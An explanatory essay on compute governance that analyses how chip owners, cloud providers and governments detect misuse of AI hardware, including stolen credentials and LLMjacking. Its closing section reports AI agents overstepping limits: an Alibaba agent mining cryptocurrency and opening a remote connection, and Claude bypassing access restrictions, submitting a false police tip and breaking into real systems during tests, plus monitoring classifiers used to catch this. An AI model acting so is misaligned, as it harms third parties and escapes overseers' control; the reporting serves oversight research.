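# Detecting the misuse of computing hardware, and what it means for compute governance

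## Who controls AI chips, and what counts as misuse

Compute governance is the use of control over computing hardware to shape what people do with artificial intelligence (AI). Compute means computing power used for AI, measured in operations or chip-hours. Governments already practise compute governance when they subsidise chip factories, pay for public computing centres and restrict exports of the best chips, and they sometimes require companies to report very large projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for it. Anyone who has a copy of data, an algorithm or a finished model can make another, but chips are physical objects, and whoever controls the building they are in can cut the power.

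Cutting power to AI chips helps only against misuse that somebody notices in time. Anyone relying on this therefore needs to know who holds the chips, who might misuse them, and what traces the misuse would leave. A trace is any effect of use that someone other than the user can observe, such as heat, power draw, a bill or a log entry.

### Chips, clusters and datacentres

An AI chip is a datacentre processor specialised for AI work. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used one in 2023 and 2024. Such a chip does arithmetic, very fast and many sums at a time. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and by Nvidia's specifications an H100 can do about 990 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, while drawing up to 700 watts. (The specification sheet prints double that speed, which applies only to calculations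 where the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.)

AI chips vary in speed across generations and designs, so analysts measure a fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the industry, converts chips by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these peak speeds. By this measure, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes about three months, about 16 million of those were running by then.

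Large AI jobs need many chips at once, so they run on clusters, which are sets of AI chips linked to work on one job. The chips must keep exchanging partial results, so operators usually pack them close together and connect them with fast networking. A cluster sits in a datacentre, a building or group of buildings with the power supply and cooling to keep it running. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest AI datacentre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws about fifty times as much and holds nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

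### Training and inference

Training builds or changes a model. The cluster runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that make it up. Training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at its peak speed would take about 3,200 years to do that much computation. Twenty thousand H100s would take about two months, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their peak.

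Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training, perhaps a few dozen according to Sastry and colleagues. But serving millions of users means running many copies, and they concluded that most AI compute goes to inference, citing an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business. The split looks different at a company that builds its own models. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development includes many experiments as well as the final training runs.

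Misuse is harder to catch when someone runs a leading model than when they train one, because training takes a facility that is hard to overlook and running a copy does not. Anyone who copies the model's weights can skip the training.

### Renting chips from a distance

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent it from cloud providers, which hire out computing power over the internet. Microsoft also rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and hires them out again to its own customers. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire datacentre,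 Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI.

Customers use rented chips remotely. A customer opens an account, and the provider issues a credential, which is a password, key or token that a computer accepts as proof of identity. The customer's software sends the credential over the network with its instructions. The provider's system checks the credential, assigns chips to the job, and meters the use for billing. Some customers rent chips and run whatever software they like on them, while others pay only for answers from a model that the provider runs. Small jobs are cheap. Spheron, a rental company, listed an H100 at $2.65 an hour in November 2026, so eight of them for a day would cost about $509.

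The credential is the weak point because the provider's system checks it but has no direct way to check who is using it. Anyone with a working copy can send instructions that look like the customer's own.

### The defenders and what they hold

A defender is whoever controls the hardware, or has authority over it, and wants to stop its misuse. An operator is whoever runs the chips day to day. The defender and the operator may be the same company or adversaries.

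A chip owner or cloud provider has the most direct control over AI chips because it holds the building, the power supply and the network connections that every instruction must pass through. It could cut the power, but it will normally take a narrower step, such as closing one customer's account without affecting others.

Governments have authority over AI chips, but companies own most of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. A government that wants chips switched off therefore usually has to order someone else to do it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists three things that may give a state some control over compute: the territory where the chips sit, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the company that sells the chips. Territory is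 the usual basis for jurisdiction, but a state can also claim jurisdiction over its own companies' conduct abroad. For this reason, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) calls datacentre operators jurisdictional "hooks". A government could have them keep records, check what AI companies say about their use of compute, and enforce rules in countries where it has no police.

The seller's nationality would matter most if chips were built so that they could be disabled remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that this would put critical infrastructure everywhere under the control of a few chip-producing states, at present mainly the United States, and predicts that importing countries will resist. That seems right, so this kind of control may be weakest in the countries where a chip-producing state has no other way to control how chips are used.

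The parties to an agreement, such as states that have promised one another to limit certain training runs, are in the hardest position because each controls only its own chips. They can hope for a verifier, an outside body that checks what an operator does without having to trust the operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that such checks could cover the number of chips in use, their energy consumption, their location, and whether AI systems follow declared procedures. It also describes neutral datacentres that the parties would build and guard together, giving each some physical control. Without such an arrangement, a party that catches a violation cannot shut down the chips involved, though it can protest, retaliate or stop selling chips.

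### Three kinds of misuse

Misuse of AI chips can take quite different forms, and the form determines what a defender has to notice and whether it can do anything afterwards.

One kind of misuse is diversion, in which someone moves chips to a place where they aren't allowed. The main current case is smuggling past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a gap in the trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI reads the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics are indirect evidence, and by the time they can be compared, the people the controls were meant to exclude already have the chips and the defender has lost physical control of them.

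Another kind of misuse is forbidden work by the operator. The chips are where they should be, and everyone using them has the operator's permission, but the job breaks a law or an agreement. A developer might skip the safety measures that a law requires for large training runs, or a state might train a larger model than it had agreed to. Because the operator is the one breaking the rule, a government or a treaty partner has to detect the violation, either from outside or from what the operator declares. Sastry and colleagues point out that legal penalties can follow only if the legal system knows that the violation occurred.

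The remaining kind is stolen or abused access. An intruder logs in with an engineer's password, a customer signs up under a false name, or a genuine customer uses rented chips for something the contract forbids. The defender still holds the hardware and can end the misuse at any time, but it may have no reason to look, because it sees a valid credential and one job among thousands.

Real cases can move between these categories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can get round controls on the location or shipment of hardware by renting datacentre capacity in another country. No chip crosses a border, so customs officers would find nothing, and the case becomes one of access. Stolen weights are a worse problem, because a thief who copies a model out of a well-guarded datacentre can run it on chips bought or rented elsewhere, which the original owner doesn't control.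 Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find out which computers were running such copies.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of compute: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any. They rate a finished model low on detectability.

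Detectability means that outsiders can find large-scale AI work, because it takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. Sastry and colleagues caution that an operator could put a datacentre underground or inside another industrial site. They add that finding a datacentre does not reveal which models are in it, or whether it is doing AI work.

AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it from someone who does, and a chip that one person is using is unavailable to others. Information has neither feature. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

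Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking, whereas nobody has a good way to measure a research team's talent. Regulators can therefore write numerical rules for compute.

Finally, the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. A regulator who wants to know where new chips are going has few firms to ask, which strengthens the other properties too. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated than the paper's figure of over 90% for Nvidia might suggest, because that figure covers only graphics processors, one type of datacentre chip. Nvidia's products still supply most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

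How much of this works in practice is less certain. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper by some of the same researchers, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that many of its mechanisms "have only seen cursory investigation". They also invite some suspicion of the longer paper, because several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

Detectability is the property under test here because excludability often depends on it. A provider can refuse strangers in advance without detecting anything, but it can't expel someone who already has access until it knows they are there. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that hackers "can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected", and propose in a footnote that monitoring energy and compute use could detect them. That is a much more demanding claim than the claim that large datacentres are detectable.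 A datacentre that draws 100 megawatts is easy to find, but an intruder using a few dozen of its chips adds almost nothing to its total power draw.

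## How to tell whether physical control will help

A defender has to notice that AI chips are being misused and then act to stop it, and both take time. If the two delays together last longer than the misuse, the defender will switch off the chips only after the damage is done.

For decades, security engineers have compared the time an attacker needs with the time a defender needs to detect the attack and react. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace this approach in computer security to Winn Schwartau, who introduced "time-based security" in 1999. Schwartau illustrates it with the Cold War, when the United States would have had roughly 18 to 22 minutes to launch its own missiles after a Soviet launch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, applies similar reasoning to guards and fences. In No. 49-T of its Nuclear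 Security Series, it rates a site's defences by the chance of detecting an intruder on the most vulnerable route early enough to interrupt the theft or sabotage. It adds that if a simple calculation shows that the guards can't arrive in time, detailed simulations are unnecessary. It makes sense to do the same calculation for AI chips before paying for a monitor.

### The timing condition

Let D be the detection delay, R the response time (from the moment the defender knows to the moment the chips stop), and T the time the misuse needs from start to finish. Control of the chips can stop the misuse if

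D + R < T

R is easy to underestimate. Cutting the power takes seconds, but first someone has to check that the alarm is genuine, and someone with the authority to cut it has to decide whether to do so. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare ways of finding hidden AI chips and acknowledge that their analysis stops at detection. Anyone who takes a detection delay from work like this still has to add R.

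T depends on the kind of harm. Some harms happen all at once. After an intruder has copied a secret file, stopping them a minute late is as bad as stopping them a year late. Other harms build up with use. If an intruder plans to run a fraud operation on someone else's chips for 30 days and the defender stops it on day 10, two-thirds of the harm never happens. The condition is therefore strict only for the first kind of harm, since stopping the second kind late still prevents some of it. A forbidden training run is closer to the first kind, though a half-trained model may already be worth something.

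### The chance of noticing in time

Nobody knows D in advance, so it helps to work with probabilities. The simplest assumption is that the misuse is equally likely to come to light on every day it lasts. Call the daily rate λ (lambda). The chance of getting through one day unnoticed is then e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of getting through T days is e^(−λT). So the chance that the defender notices within T days is

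1 − e^(−λT)

and the average detection delay is 1/λ days. A detection in the last R days comes too late, so the chance of actually stopping the misuse uses T − R in place of T.

Suppose a misuse takes 90 days and the defender needs ten days to respond, leaving 80 days to detect it. A monitor with an average detection delay of 80 days gives a 63% chance of stopping the misuse. For a 90% chance, the average delay must be about 35 days. However long the misuse takes, a 90% chance requires an average delay of less than half the time available for detection.

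Real delays don't follow the formula exactly. Farhang and Grossklags looked at 150 hacking and malware incidents from before 2017 that had exact discovery times, and the average delay before discovery was 198 days. If the discovery rate were constant, that average would mean victims discovered about 10% of the incidents within 20 days, but they discovered 23%. A few incidents went unnoticed for years and pulled the average up, so an average delay can understate the chance of early discovery. Misuse that leaves no trace the monitor measures is a worse problem, because λ is then zero and waiting longer doesn't help.

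### Deterrence without reliable detection

A defender who would usually be too late may still prevent misuse by making it a bad bet. Let p be the chance of detection. Let G be what a violator gains by getting away with it, compared with obeying the rule, and let L be the penalty, meaning everything the violator loses by being caught, compared with getting away with it. The rule deters if

p × L > G

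Controlling the chips is a weak deterrent by itself. If the defender only switches them off, the violator loses only the gain, so L equals G and the condition fails for any p below 100%. To be deterred, the violator must have more at stake, such as a fine, a prison sentence or money already spent on the attempt.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example in which two countries agree to pause AI development and each could secretly continue. Obeying is worth 2.5 to a country, getting away with a violation is worth 3.2, and getting caught is worth 1.0, because the other country then resumes its own development. So G is 0.7, L is 2.2, and a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter a violation. These values are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the inputs.

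In this example, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, and cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. The two countries would not spend more on monitoring than they gain from cooperating, and even at that limit the chance of detection is only about 49%. They may therefore be able to afford enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not enough to reliably prevent it. Relying on deterrence is acceptable if the defender can tolerate an occasional violation, but a poor choice if a single successful one would be catastrophic.

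Quick detection also reduces what a state gains by breaking an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a violation that starts a race to develop AI. The violator's chance of winning might be close to 50% if the other side finds out quickly, but much higher if the violator builds a large lead before being detected.

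None of this works on someone the defender can't identify or reach. A stolen credential identifies its owner, so the thief may expect no penalty.

### A training run and a stolen credential

A forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would need about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. This assumes that an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, the figure used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), and that the chips average 40% of that speed. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s.

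The estimate of the cluster's power draw depends on how much overhead is counted for each chip. An H100 itself draws 0.7 kilowatts. If the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling together draw the same amount, each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts and the whole cluster draws about 45 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten allow only about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give 32 megawatts.

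Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from their cooling equipment, although they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. An operator without a suitable site has to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier AI datacentre so far at around four months. The defender may therefore have that long before the run begins.

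Shavit points out that training a model for criminal use takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and differs at most in code and data. If the rule forbids only some large runs, the defender therefore needs to examine a run's code and data. Shavit's basic inspection scheme is meant to catch a forbidden run within a set number of days after it ends, which is soon enough to punish the operator but too late to stop the run. To catch it earlier, Shavit suggests looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size, and checking chips on a rolling basis.

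An intruder with a stolen credential can copy a model using one login and hardly any chips. Stored at one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The intruder leaves behind a login that the system accepts as valid and a record of a large transfer out of the building, which may look like ordinary traffic.

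The table compares the two cases. The response times are assumptions: ten days for a government to get an order and have it carried out, and one minute for a provider that closes accounts automatically.

| | Forbidden training run | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | About 32,000 H100s | One login, few chips or none |
| Traces | Building, cooling, about 45 megawatts of power, chip purchases | Valid login, outgoing transfer |
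| Time the misuse needs (T) | 90 days, plus construction if there is no site | About 13 minutes |
| Detection delay (D) | Could be negative if outsiders see the site being built; no limit if the operator hides the site or passes the job off as permitted | Often days or months in older break-ins |
| Response time (R) | 10 days | 1 minute |
| Outcome | Control works if D is under 80 days | Control fails unless D is under 12 minutes |

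Farhang and Grossklags found only five older break-ins with a figure for how long the thieves took to get the data out. Four of these also had a figure for how long discovery took, and in all four the thieves had the data out before they were discovered. In one, the theft took two days and discovery took 15. Five incidents prove little about present-day defences, but defenders would have to be far faster than they were in these cases to meet a 12-minute limit.

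The two cases also differ in what a failed attempt costs. At the $2.65 an hour that Spheron charged for an H100, the training run would use about $184 million worth of chip time. An operator stopped halfway through would lose the money spent on chip time so far, on top of the penalty, while the thief would lose almost nothing from a failed attempt.

The 90 days in the first case are also an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. An operator willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900 H100s. The defender would then have four times as long to stop the run, but the site would be smaller than those Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find. Shavit calculates that stretching the run helps the operator much less if inspectors sample the chips themselves, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish the same run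 in about two days if it could use all its chips at the same efficiency. Nobody could overlook a site that large, but a defender who needs ten days to respond could not stop the run even after spotting it in the first minute.

### What nuclear inspectors do about time

The IAEA has faced a version of this problem since the 1970s. Its inspectors check that countries aren't turning civil nuclear material into weapons. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the official objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agency's advisers then had to put numbers on "significant" and "timely".

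A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

The deadline comes from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built its secret workshops and tested everything else. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA also gives a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, in states where it has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity:

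| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to the 2001 edition, inspectors planning how much material to sample aim for a 90% chance of detection when they want high assurance and 20% when low assurance is enough. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies they have to investigate.

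For the most dangerous material, these goals fail the timing condition. Cochran objects that a month is longer than the 7–10 days a state would need. The evidence is that in 1945 Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a ten-day goal would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure, or for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. Cochran adds that inspections were in practice less frequent than the goals required. The goals are useful mostly as a deterrent, since a state that expects exposure within a month may decide against trying even if nobody could stop it.

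The same scheme could be applied to AI, with a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP as the significant quantity and the time an operator's chips need to reach it as the conversion time. But the conversion time would have to vary from site to site. A detection goal of one month would be adequate for the cluster of 32,000 H100s but too long to be useful for Colossus 2.

The deadline for detecting a violation would also get shorter over time. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a rival that has stopped. Because the trailing country's stock of chips keeps growing while both obey the agreement, it would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspectorate that took ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

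Nuclear inspectors can detect diverted plutonium by weighing what is in the store and comparing the result with the records. Counting chips would not reveal a forbidden training run, because chips that have spent three months on one are still in their racks. Inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used, which is much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

Late discovery is also less useful for computing hardware than for plutonium, because there may be nothing left to recover. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium can't be copied, and a government can still look for them. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

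Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb of a given design needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. Some dangerous abilities never needed much compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures better than any human with less than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold used here. They conclude that compute governance best suits risks from a small number of compute-intensive models. The idea of a significant quantity doesn't apply to the stolen credential, because one login is enough.

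### Refusing access in advance

One could object that the focus on detection is misplaced, because a government that blocks a sale or a provider that turns down a customer doesn't have to detect anything.

Physical control requires the defender to know whom to refuse. Sometimes there is a usable test, such as the buyer's country, but it is often crude. Shavit describes the 2022 US controls on chip sales to China as partly a response to fears of military use and human rights abuses. The same chips also have harmless uses, and a seller can't tell in advance how a buyer will use them, so the controls block harmless and harmful uses alike. Heim and colleagues think that acting in advance is appropriate when the harm would be too great to compensate, and that penalties after the fact are probably better for most other misuse. Refusing customers doesn't stop a thief with a stolen credential, because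 the thief looks like a customer the provider has already accepted.

The alternative is to cap what every user can do, which requires no judgement about who is honest. If no customer could use more than 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight years. If the provider limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of the speed assumed above, copying the terabyte would take nine days instead of 13 minutes. Such a cap may not stop the misuse, but it makes T longer, so a slow detector has a chance of catching it in time. Designers could also build caps into the chips, for instance by limiting how many other chips each one can exchange data with at high speed.

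Caps apply to permitted work too. A developer with a lawful reason to train a large model will ask for an exemption, and whoever grants it still has to tell permitted use from forbidden use. A customer can also evade a cap by opening several accounts, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

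## Misuse that looks like ordinary use: stolen credentials and small jobs

To stop a thief who runs small jobs with a stolen credential, the defender has to notice that the wrong person is using the account. Refusing customers or capping their use does not stop the thief.

### What a stolen credential leaves behind

A customer's program usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another.) The provider's system looks up the key, confirms that nobody has cancelled it, and checks what its owner is allowed to do. A copied key passes all of these checks, so the system logs the thief's job under the customer's name.

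The thief's behaviour may still look odd. The login may come from a country where the customer has no staff, or at four in the morning. The account may suddenly gain new permissions, because the first stolen credential seldom gives access to everything. The bill may jump, or data may start flowing to an unfamiliar address. But employees travel and work at night, and a company launching a new product may grant permissions, spend more and send data to new places at the same time.

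Honest use is so much more common than theft that even a good detector will mostly flag honest users. Suppose a provider handles a million logins a day and thieves make ten of them. Its detector flags 95% of the thieves' logins and only 1% of the honest ones. On an average day it will flag nine or ten thefts and about 10,000 honest logins, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is genuine. In general, if b is the share of logins that thieves make, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

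(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 honest logins to about one in 105,000. Otherwise, people have to sort through the alarms, and if each takes ten minutes to check, 10,000 a day would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts.

Combining traces reduces false alarms, but less so when the traces tend to occur together. Suppose a provider handles a million honest logins a day, of which 1% come from an unusual place and 1% come at an unusual hour, and it raises an alarm only when a login shows both. If the two traces were independent, only about 100 honest logins a day would set off an alarm. But they aren't independent, since an employee on another continent will also log in at odd hours. If half of the honest logins from unusual places also come at unusual hours, the provider still gets 5,000 false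 alarms a day.

Automatic responses have the same problem. A provider can close an account within a minute of an alarm, but doing so with the detector above would lock out 10,000 honest users a day. Asking flagged users for a second proof of identity would disrupt honest users less, and it works if the thief can't supply one.

### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google business, investigates break-ins for affected organisations. In its 2025 investigations, the median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days, up from 11 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers. The IT workers are probably the closest match in these figures to someone using a stolen credential. They take remote jobs under false identities, so their employers issue them credentials and they don't need to break in.

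The figures in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. They therefore leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, those that victims handled themselves, and probably much of the opportunistic theft of computing power. Extortion also lowers the median, because criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom reveal themselves, whereas someone who only wants to use the chips has good reason to stay hidden. Even in this sample, organisations found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time.

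The 14-day figure covers every way of getting in, and SecurityWeek reports that only 9% of the cases began with stolen credentials. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity checks played a material role in nearly 90% of investigations. These figures are compatible because the 9% counts only the intruder's first step, while Palo Alto Networks counts weaknesses that matter at any stage. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw will often look for passwords next.

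In IBM's annual study of data breaches, organisations took an average of 243 days to identify and contain a breach that abused valid accounts, according to Enzoic, a security company. The average for all breaches was 247 days, with 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. If the time divides in the same proportion for valid-account breaches, they take about 180 days to identify.

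Surprisingly, these breaches took no longer to detect than the rest, even though a valid credential hides an intruder well. The comparison may be weak, because intruders use valid accounts at some stage of most breaches, however the breach is classified.

IBM gathers its data with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports a sample of 602 organisations this year, and Alston Privacy describes it as a survey of organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026. The delays therefore depend on what each organisation could work out about when its breach began. The sample can't include organisations that never discovered their breach, and it probably also leaves out those whose intruders used their chips but took no data.

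IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 are hard to compare because the first is a mean, the second is a median, and the samples contain different victims. Which figure a defender uses may not matter much, because intruders can be far faster than either. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. If half of all intrusions are discovered within 14 days, and the chance of discovery is the same at every moment, then the chance of discovery within 72 minutes is about 0.25%. Even with a median of one day, it would be only 3.4%.

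### Hijacked accounts and their bills

Criminals who hijacked cloud accounts used to mine cryptocurrency on them, running calculations that earn digital coins. Many now target AI models instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes this trade, which is named after large language models. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a day, and that some victims' bills reached as much as $1 million before the criminals lost access.

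One such operation, Jet Night, sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe it can profit only by using stolen keys. Someone supplying Jet Night used one victim's keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night has since told its subscribers about several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the theft and cancelled their keys. In another case, criminals resold a company's access and used up the quotas on its account.

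These thefts usually show up as a sudden rise in requests and charges. The provider is badly placed to act on it, because only the customer knows that nobody in the company ordered the work. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish report on a briefing by Google, notes that the provider treats requests made with stolen credentials as ordinary use and charges the customer for them, and that the invoice alerts the customer late.

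A spending alert would catch some thieves quickly and others never. The thief who supplied Jet Night cost the victim about $125,000 an hour, so an alert set at $1,000 above normal daily spending would go off within about half a minute, provided the spending data updated that fast. Eight stolen H100s cost $509 a day at Spheron's price and would never set it off. At a company that spends $1 million a day on computing, with ordinary swings of 5%, theft of $50,000 a day could be mistaken for normal variation.

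Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google's researchers contrast the gradual drain from mining with the sudden bills from stolen AI access. A thief who has just obtained a key may leave hardly any trace. One group collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

### Misuse by the operator's own models

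*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools). Nobody had stolen anything in this case, but early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

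The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The team regards both as side effects of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by trial and error.

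The operator had full control of the chips and was watching its training statistics, but the first warning came from network traffic. Mining shows up there because a miner has to exchange data with other computers. If the agent had used the chips for something that needed no outside connection, the firewall would have had nothing to flag. The team gives no figure for how long the mining had gone on before the first alert, so we can learn little from this case about detection delay.

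Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes dated cases of four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

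In the best documented case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), one page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as though it might know something about a case. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) cites a police statement that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. The police, who had not noticed the tip themselves, called the delay "unacceptable".

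Anthropic was running the test and could have stopped it. But filling in one form takes very little computing, and the chips' power draw and running time would not have distinguished it from the rest of the test. A cloud provider that owned the chips would have had even less information, since it would have seen only a regular customer running a model.

Anthropic's earlier investigations suggest that detection is slow in such cases mostly because nobody is looking. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and within another day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had instructions to break into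 a simulated target, and Anthropic had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed one incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports this fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August among records that the first search had skipped. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That was 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each incident, more than any human team could have read. AI reviewers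 make searches on this scale practical, which may be the most promising change in the whole area for an operator that keeps full records.

Anthropic also does some of its checking earlier now, by running a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, during its tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, as Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A false alarm only interrupts a test, so Anthropic can tolerate many more of them than a provider with paying customers can. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access altogether for its internal evaluations.

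### When the thief takes the model itself

In all of these cases, a defender who discovered the misuse could end it by cancelling a key or stopping a job. This no longer works if the thief copies the model's weights. The owner's chips keep running the original model, and switching them off would only cut off the owner's customers.
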